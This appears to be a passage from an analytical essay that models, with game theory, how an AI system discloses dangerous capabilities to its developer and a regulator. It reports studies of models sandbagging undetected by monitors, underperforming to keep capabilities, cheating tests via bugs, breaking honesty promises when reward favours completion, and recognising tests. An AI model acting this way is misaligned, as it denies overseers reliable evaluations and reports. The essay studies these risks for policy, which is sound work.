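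OpenAI also announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This capability level corresponds to H in the running example. In this case the sender was the developer, which made the message public and released the model with stronger safeguards.

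Even when a test is compulsory, a capable system can stay silent in the game's sense by failing it on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being detected by monitors designed to catch this, but only after researchers instructed it to. The finding is therefore evidence that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it is inclined to.

If the system always does its best, the test becomes an ordinary measurement. The developer then becomes the sender, because it decides whether to forward a certificate to the regulator or withhold it. The relevant incentives are the developer's, and the system's payoffs no longer matter.

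Cheating creates the opposite problem. According to Forkast, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously evaluated. The cheating included exploiting bugs in the tests to improve results. A pass obtained this way proves H only if a weak system could not have found the same shortcut. If capable systems always pass and weak ones pass by cheating with probability c, then at a prior of 0.4 the regulator will restrict a passing system only if c is below 4/9.

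### Does it reason strategically?

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to choose an action equal to that number. The model's payoff was highest if the action exceeded the number by a small amount b, which varied between rounds. When b is 0.12, for example, theory predicts that the sender can credibly reveal only which of two ranges contains the number.

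The models revealed far more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, their messages scored about 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.18 for that equilibrium. They usually named the true number plus b. A receiver who knew b could subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made little difference.

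When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models often gave a correct range, in up to 99% of messages for the best one, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models could produce the answer but did not use it unprompted. Using it would have given them a lower payoff than near-full revelation, because the receiver was a statistical program that learned from the messages each model actually sent. The experiment therefore cannot show what the models would do when vagueness gives the sender a higher payoff.

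The two-type game leaves no room for a small, predictable exaggeration that the developer could subtract.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied messages that mixed checkable and uncheckable claims. Five models took turns as sender and receiver in games based on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender chose which facts to state, and the receiver could pay to check some of them. A further experiment, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, varied how much the receiver could check. When nothing was checkable, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth of every stated fact, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and instead left out unfavourable ones. The receiver judged most accurately in that version and least accurately when it could check nothing.

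In the larger games, senders left out at least half of the facts, weighted by importance. Disclosure theory predicts that senders will omit facts, but it also predicts that receivers will punish omissions. Three receivers with clear results made almost no deduction, on average, for missing facts. A developer or regulator that uses a language model to read reports should not assume that the model will be sceptical of gaps. Models that did well as senders tended to do worse as receivers.

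*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in 62 persuasion problems with known solutions. Only two, both reasoning models, matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them in further experiments. More capable models may do better, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues show that a model can find an equilibrium and still not play it.

A system can also learn to behave strategically without reasoning about strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned by trial and error to reveal less as their interests diverged from the receiver's. If a system neither reasons strategically nor learns to act as if it did, the equilibrium is a poor prediction of its behaviour. A capable system might then prove H to the regulator against its own interests, or stay silent when the developer will infer from silence that it is weak.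 The receivers could better predict what such a system will do from how similar systems have behaved than from the payoffs.

### When one receiver trains the sender

The developer, unlike the investors or voters in the older models, can change the sender's preferences. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, so the developer partly chooses v_H, v_L, w_H and w_L.

In Case B, a system that can prove nothing will not tell the truth in public. Suppose the developer trains it to place more value on accurate decisions by the developer, raising v_H from 1 to 3 and v_L from −3 to −1. The sums v_H + w_H and v_L + w_L then rise from −2 to 0, which is just enough to make truthful public statements an equilibrium. The regulator benefits too, although the system's payoffs from the regulator's actions have not changed. The developer could also make the system more eager to hide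 H from the regulator, and truthful public statements would then not be an equilibrium.

The regulator can rely on the system's incentives only if it knows what they are, and the developer can retrain the system without announcing it. The regulator may therefore need evidence about how the developer trained the system before judging an unproven statement. A certificate of H is valid whatever the system's motives, but those motives still affect whether the system shows it.

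Developers also do not fully control what training produces. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what earns reward from the grader, the process that scores a model's work. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

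A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on which behavior was described as rewarded. In the game, the audience with the most influence on such a system may be the grader, whose scores need not reflect what the developer wants. The company did not release these versions, so the results show what training can produce but not how the company's products behave.

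Asking the system whether training has worked is also unreliable. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered models towards different dispositions by adjusting their internal states. Steering based on descriptions of risk attitudes or personality clearly changed how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 comparisons, but clearly changed their risk-taking in none of 40. Training for honesty could similarly produce a system that describes itself as candid but discloses no more than before.

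Tests of behaviour are better evidence, but training can affect those too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

A developer that can retrain the system may also respond to a certificate by removing the dangerous ability instead of deploying the system. Suppose that removal gives the system a payoff of −3, that the developer chooses it with probability r after seeing proof of H, and that it shelves silent systems. If we ignore the regulator, a capable system in Case B proves H only if (1 − r) − 3r ≥ 0, so r can be at most 1/4. In Case A, the limit is 1/2. GPT-5's behavior in Apollo's tests fits this incentive, since the model underperformed to avoid losing capabilities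 it needed for its goal. A developer that often removes the abilities it discovers may therefore find fewer of them, unless it also trains away the system's incentive to keep them.

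## Which arrangement the developer should prefer

When a developer decides how its AI system may report, it also decides how much the regulator will learn. The arrangement that suits the developer may suit neither the regulator nor the system, so the arrangements need to be ranked separately for each of the three.

### What information is worth to each receiver

At the prior of 0.4, learning the type raises the developer's average payoff from 2.8 to 4.6 and the regulator's from 3.6 to 5.2. A receiver that cares only about its own action and the type never loses by learning more, because it can always ignore the information. But Farrell and Gibbons note that a receiver may prefer to stay ignorant, or to have others think it is ignorant, if they would react to its being informed.

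This exception can apply to the developer. Suppose the developer loses an amount c whenever the regulator restricts the system, whether or not the system has been deployed. An informed regulator restricts every capable system, so the developer loses 0.4c on average. An uninformed regulator restricts nothing at this prior. The developer gains 1.8 from its own information and loses 0.4c from the regulator's. The gain and the loss are equal when c is 4.5, nearly two-thirds of the 7 that the developer earns by deploying a capable system.

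### When the system can prove either type

The table gives average payoffs in Case B, assuming that each arrangement leads to its most informative equilibrium.

| Arrangement | Developer | Regulator | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels to both | 4.6 − 0.4c | 5.2 | −2 |
| Public channel | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Private channel to the developer only | 4.6 | 3.6 | −0.8 |
| Private channel to the regulator only | 2.8 − 0.4c | 5.2 | −0.2 |

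On a public channel, both types stay silent, because no shared interpretation of silence would lead both to certify. The developer therefore prefers private channels to both receivers if c is below 4.5. If c is above 4.5, it prefers the public channel because neither receiver learns anything from it. When a developer argues for public certification, the regulator should ask whether the system is likely to certify anything.

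For any positive c, the developer does best with a channel to itself alone, but only if the developer's behaviour doesn't reveal to the regulator what the system disclosed. If the regulator can infer H from deployment, a capable system in Case B stops proving H, and the developer's payoff falls back to 2.8.

The system most prefers the public channel, in line with Koessler's general result on mutual subversion, and least prefers private channels to both receivers. A developer with a Case B system therefore shouldn't let the system choose the arrangement.

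In Case A, both types can certify in public as well as in private, so either arrangement gives the developer 4.6 − 0.4c and the regulator 5.2. The developer and its system both do better by keeping the regulator uninformed. A channel to the developer alone still gives the developer 4.6, and it gives the system 2.4 on average instead of 2.

### When the system can prove only high capability

The more realistic evidence structure, in which only H is provable, gives these payoffs:

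| Case and channel | Developer | Regulator | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, private to both | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Case A, public | 4.6 − 0.4c | 5.2 | 2 |
| Case B, private to both | 4.6 | 3.6 | −0.8 |
| Case B, public | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1 |

The developer never does worse with the private channel than with the public one. In Case A it avoids the loss from restrictions, and in Case B it learns something it could not learn in public. The regulator gains 1.6 from the public channel in Case A but gets the same payoff from either channel in Case B, where it learns nothing.

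If nothing is provable, the developer prefers the public channel in Case A when c is below 4.5, because public statements give it 4.6 − 0.4c and private ones give it 2.8. In Case B, neither channel informs anyone.

### When the regulator restricts by default

The developer's preference for privacy depends on what an uninformed regulator does. At a prior of 0.7, the regulator restricts every system it knows nothing about. In Case B with both types provable, the developer gets 5.8 − 0.7c from private channels to both receivers, 5.8 − c from a channel to itself alone, and 4.9 − c from a public channel. It now wants the regulator to be informed, because the regulator can then avoid restricting weak systems needlessly.

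If only H is provable, the same prior also changes the ranking in Case A. Under private disclosure, the regulator learns nothing and restricts every system, so the developer gets 5.8 − c. Under public disclosure, capable systems publish their proof and the regulator does not restrict those that publish nothing, so the developer gets 5.8 − 0.7c. Developers therefore have a reason to support public certification if the regulator is known to restrict when in doubt, and a reason to prefer confidential briefings if it is known not to.

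### If the system stays silent anyway

At a prior of 0.4, both types can also stay silent in every channel, and the developer then gets 2.8 and the regulator 3.6 under any arrangement. In Case B with both types provable, let x be the probability that private channels inform the developer and y the probability that they inform the regulator. Compared with public silence, private channels change the developer's payoff by 1.8x − 0.4cy. If x and y are equal, the comparison gives the same result as before. Private channels can be worse for the developer if weak systems are more willing to prove their type to the regulator than capable systems are to prove theirs to the developer.

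Economists have proposed several tests of which equilibrium to expect. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) assumes that a sender reveals the whole truth when it would gain nothing by hiding any of it. When only H is provable, this assumption rules out the silent equilibrium with the developer, as a small reward for proof would. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that such "truth-leaning" equilibria may not exist when the receiver has only finitely many actions, though one does exist in the running game.

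*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) proposes a less favourable test. An equilibrium fails it if some group of types could announce a joint deviation that would benefit every member once the receiver understood exactly which types had joined. In the paper's example, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter, and can either prove this or say nothing. The two possibilities are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from the suitable challenger, 0 from the other challenger and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent.

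If the incumbent always stays silent, the voter re-elects him. There are also equilibria in which she learns the truth, but they require her to believe, when he is silent, that one particular state is at least 90% likely. That belief is unjustified, since the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both states. Both types would gain if he announced that he will reveal nothing whichever state is true, so only the equilibrium in which he always stays silent passes the test.

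The same reasoning gives different results for the AI system's private and public disclosures. When disclosure to the developer is private, full revelation survives because a capable system is deployed whether it certifies or joins a general silence, so it gains nothing by joining. When disclosure is public in Case A, each type gets 2 from revelation and 3 from silence, so both would welcome an announcement that all systems will stay silent, and revelation fails. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about a receiver with a third action that the sender always prefers. The sender's refusal to reveal anything would then be credible and would arguably destroy the honest equilibrium.

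This application goes beyond the test's original setting, since Gieczewski and Titova assume one receiver and a sender whose preferences do not vary with its type. They find that truth-leaning outcomes pass the test in the games Hart and colleagues study. The result here gives the developer a further reason to prefer private channels at a prior of 0.4. For the regulator, it also means that the 5.2 in the public row for Case A is less secure than the 4.6 in the private row.

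### What the choice of channel reveals

Farrell and Gibbons's model was too simple to show what a listener should infer from the sender's choice of channel. In the running game at a prior of 0.4, both types can get their best outcome by choosing public silence, so a listener learns nothing about the sender's type from that choice.

At a prior of 0.2, the choice can matter. Suppose that only H is provable and that the regulator can see which systems ask to brief the developer in private, but not what they say. A capable system wants such a briefing, because otherwise the developer would shelve it. If only capable systems asked, the request would reveal their type and the regulator would restrict them. If a share s of weak systems asks too, the probability of H after a request is

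0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8s).

The regulator leaves these systems alone only if this is at most 0.6, so s must be at least 1/6. Weak systems have no reason to prefer asking or refusing, since the developer shelves them and the regulator leaves them alone either way. A capable system therefore cannot count on them for cover.

A developer can remove this risk by routinely holding a private briefing with every system. It should also choose the channel before testing begins. If it chose afterwards, it would want to publish reassuring results and file the others in confidence, and a regulator that understood this would treat a confidential filing as a sign of H. The regulator can't infer the type from a channel fixed in advance, though it may still learn something about c, since a developer that insists on hearing the system alone probably expects restrictions to be expensive.

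### Whether the developer gains by committing in advance

So far, the developer has responded to each disclosure as seems best at the time. It could instead announce a binding rule for how it will respond to each possible disclosure. Hart and colleagues show that, in a broad class of games, the receiver does no better with such a rule than in the best equilibrium without one.

In one example, a dean wants to pay a professor exactly what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence about their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, professors with good evidence show it and get 90, while those with bad evidence hide it. The dean pays everyone who shows no evidence 50, the average value of that group.

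The dean could get professors to reveal bad evidence only by committing to pay at least as much for bad evidence as for none. Professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so this rule would make salaries less accurate.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, give the general intuition for why a receiver who cannot tell a group of types apart would not invest in the power to commit. A type that is better than the group's average would separate itself if it had proof, so if it hasn't done so, no rule can separate it. A type that is worse than average may be hiding proof, but the receiver would have to reward it for coming forward, even though the receiver wanted the proof in order to reward that type less.

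Their result allows the sender's preferences to vary with its type, as long as every type is indifferent between the same options. This condition always holds when the receiver has only two actions, so the result covers a developer that deals with its system alone and either deploys or shelves it. For instance, if only L is provable, the developer learns nothing in private. No rule could help, because a weak system would prove its type only if the developer then deployed it at least as often as one that stayed silent.

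Commitment can still protect the developer from a bad equilibrium. A binding promise not to deploy without proof of H rules out general silence and gives the developer 4.6 instead of 2.8. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) distinguishes this kind of promise from a sender's commitment to a disclosure policy. The developer could also try to obtain the sender's commitment by training the system to disclose.

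#### When a promise does help

Hart and colleagues assume that, as actions become more welcome to the sender, the receiver's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. A developer that can remove a dangerous ability may break this assumption. Suppose the developer earns 7 from deploying a capable system, 0 from shelving it and 8 from removing the ability and selling the rest, and can remove an ability only after the system has demonstrated it. Suppose also that the system prefers deployment to shelving and shelving to removal. From the system's least preferred action to its most preferred, the developer's payoffs are then 8, 0 and 7, so they have two peaks instead of one.

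Without a promise, the developer would always remove a proven ability, so capable systems would stay silent and the developer's payoff would be 2.8. If it could bind itself to deploy capable systems unchanged, its payoff would be 4.6. But once a system had proven its ability, the developer would do better to remove that ability, so the system has reason to doubt the promise.

Commitment can also help when the sender's preferences depend on its type. In another example from Hart and colleagues, half of all professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, while the rest are worth 30 and can prove it. The weaker professors want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, all professors stay silent and get 45. If the dean instead commits to paying 65 for silence and 35 for evidence, a weaker professor finds both salaries equally far from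 50 and is willing to reveal the evidence. Each professor's salary is then only 5 away from their true value. The dean has to commit to these salaries in advance because, after seeing the evidence, the dean would want to pay 30.

Osun and Ozbay, in an experiment also titled *Evidence Games*, found that commitment was valuable even where, in theory, it should not be. Some people disliked lying enough to show bad evidence against their own interest, and a receiver that could commit could take advantage of this. Senders earned more under commitment, and receivers judged them more accurately. Commitment may have the same benefits for a developer whose system has been trained to be honest, although the experiment's subjects were people.

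#### Promises by two receivers

These theorems concern one receiver. With two receivers, commitment can restore what the public channel loses in Case B. Suppose both types are provable, the developer commits to shelving any system that stays silent publicly, and the regulator commits to restricting it. Both types then certify, because the receivers must apply this harsh rule whatever they believe. The developer gets 4.6 − 0.4c and the regulator gets 5.2, the same as with private channels.

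The developer and the regulator should commit together. If only the developer commits, both types of system may still stay silent at a prior of 0.4, since the regulator then leaves them alone. The developer would then have to shelve every system, for a payoff of 1.8, which is less than it gets with no commitment.

When only H is provable, the harsh rule would lower the regulator's payoff from 3.6 to 1.6, because weak systems can't produce a certificate and the regulator would have to restrict all of them by mistake. A lenient rule works better. Suppose the regulator promises to restrict only three in ten of the systems that publicly prove H, chosen at random, and the developer shelves the silent ones. A capable system in Case B then gets 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 from proof and 0 from silence, so it publishes. The regulator's payoff rises from 3.6 to 4.08, and the developer gets 4.6 − 0.12c.

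A lighter restriction on every system that comes forward could replace the lottery. Either way, the regulator must keep its promise even when it has proof that a system is dangerous, which is hard for a public authority. The silent equilibrium also remains possible at a prior of 0.4 unless the developer commits to shelving silent systems.

### Who should order the test

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares tests that a seller orders with tests that a buyer orders. Suppose a buyer would pay 10 for a good product and 2 for a poor one, and half of all products could be good. A buyer who cannot tell them apart pays at most 6, so if a good product costs 7 to make, nobody makes one. If certificates are cheap enough, sellers with good products order them and sell at 10. The buyer can then infer that a product without a certificate is poor, because a seller with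 a good product would have shown one.

If only buyers can order tests, some sellers of poor products charge the high price and hope to escape inspection. The buyer tests some of the expensive products and learns nothing about the others from the absence of a test. Stahl and Strausz also find that a profit-seeking certifier then sets its price to keep buyers as uncertain as possible, because uncertainty creates demand for its tests. They conclude that sellers should normally order certification, but that it may be better for buyers to order it if a subsidy lowers the price of tests below cost.

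For its own purposes, the developer has reason to prefer letting the system ask for a test. A capable system has an incentive to show the developer its ability, so if it can request a test at any time and doesn't, that is evidence that it lacks the ability. If the developer instead tests only a random sample of systems, it learns nothing about the systems it doesn't test. Letting systems ask is less useful when a system may be unable to judge its own abilities, which is a reason to run ordinary tests as well.

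The argument reverses when the regulator is the audience. The developer would gladly buy proof of L, which no assessor can reliably supply, but would never buy proof of H. The regulator itself therefore has to order or require the test. At a prior of 0.4, perfect information is worth 1.6 to the regulator. A test that a capable system passes four times in five is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.28, provided the system does its best. If capable systems fail on purpose, the test is worth nothing, so the regulator should be willing to pay for good elicitation before it pays for more tests.

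#### The assessor's own incentives

An assessor that sells its services may not want to reveal as much as possible. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) study sellers who do not know the quality of their product until they buy a test. The test that is most profitable for the assessor is precise and expensive, so only some sellers buy it. Those that get bad results can then hide among those that never took it, as in Dye's model. A regulator that wants the market to be well informed prefers a less precise test that more sellers will buy. Asseyer and Weksler note that only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, which is finely graded, while 96% of the US dishwasher market carries the much coarser Energy Star label.

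*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2014) likewise finds that pass/fail certification can inform the public better than exact scores, because sellers of middling products are more likely to apply. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, certification costs 0.4, and each seller's revenue equals the quality buyers expect. With exact scores, only sellers above 0.8 apply. With a pass mark of 0.5, everyone above it applies, and the average squared error in buyers' estimates falls by about half, from 0.043 to 0.021.

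Assessors can also differ in whether they reveal what the seller already knows or what only a test can discover. In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) find that a monopoly certifier draws out all of the seller's private knowledge by offering a menu of contracts, but provides too little new information, and in one of their examples none. They therefore recommend policies that encourage certifiers to discover more. AI systems often misjudge their own abilities, so an assessor that only interviewed the system could learn everything the system believes and still miss what it can do.

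### What a regulator should allow

If the developer's and the regulator's payoffs are on the same scale, their sum roughly measures their combined gain. With both types provable in Case B, the sum is 9.8 − 0.4c with private channels to both, 8.2 with a channel to the developer alone, and 6.4 with a public channel. When c is below 4, the regulator gains more from being informed than the developer loses, though the developer would still rather keep the channel to itself.

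This sum may be a poor guide to what society should want. If c is the loss of a useful product, it is also a loss to society, but if the revenue goes to a rival, much of it is not. The public may also care more than the regulator about dangerous systems that escape restriction. If a correct restriction is worth 20 to the public, and the regulator still acts on its own payoff of 4, informing the regulator is worth 8 to the public rather than 1.6. Whether the system's own payoff should count is a moral question outside the game. If it counted equally in Case B, private channels to both would beat the public channel only when c is below 1.

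The main argument for public certification is accountability. If a report is confidential, outsiders must rely on the regulator's competence and on what the developer chooses to pass on. Outsiders only learned how the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report differed because an assessor had read both. Publication also lets researchers and rivals challenge a weak test. But a duty to publish certificates does not improve accountability if capable systems respond by producing none, as in Case B.

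The case for the public channel is stronger for claims that nobody can prove. In *Going Public*, private messages are uninformative, and any equilibrium they support also exists in public, so publicity can't make the outcome worse for the sender. Case A also favors the public channel, but under subversion the developer could believe the system only if it spoke in private.

Some details, such as a working attack, are too dangerous to publish, which is an argument for private certification. But a public report could give an attested result or a simple pass mark in place of those details, if people trust whoever designed the test.

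The other argument for private certificates is that they reveal more. This is true in Case B when the system can prove both types, but when it can prove only H, the regulator learns nothing through private channels. A developer that defends confidentiality by arguing that the regulator learns more should therefore have to show how the system could prove L.

A regulator may also not know which case it faces. Suppose only H is provable, c is 2, and a is the share of systems with Case A payoffs, while the rest have Case B payoffs. If the regulator bans private briefings, capable Case A systems publish their proof, while capable Case B systems stay silent. When a is above about 0.36, the developer shelves every silent system. The ban then raises the regulator's payoff by 1.6a and lowers the developer's by 2.8 − 2a. The regulator's gain exceeds the developer's loss only if a is above 7/9, or about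 0.78.

Below that share, the developer can reasonably object to a ban, because it would lose more by shelving capable systems than the regulator would gain by finding some of them. The regulator could respond by promising milder restrictions for systems whose proof is public. Some Case B systems that would not disclose under a ban alone would then do so.
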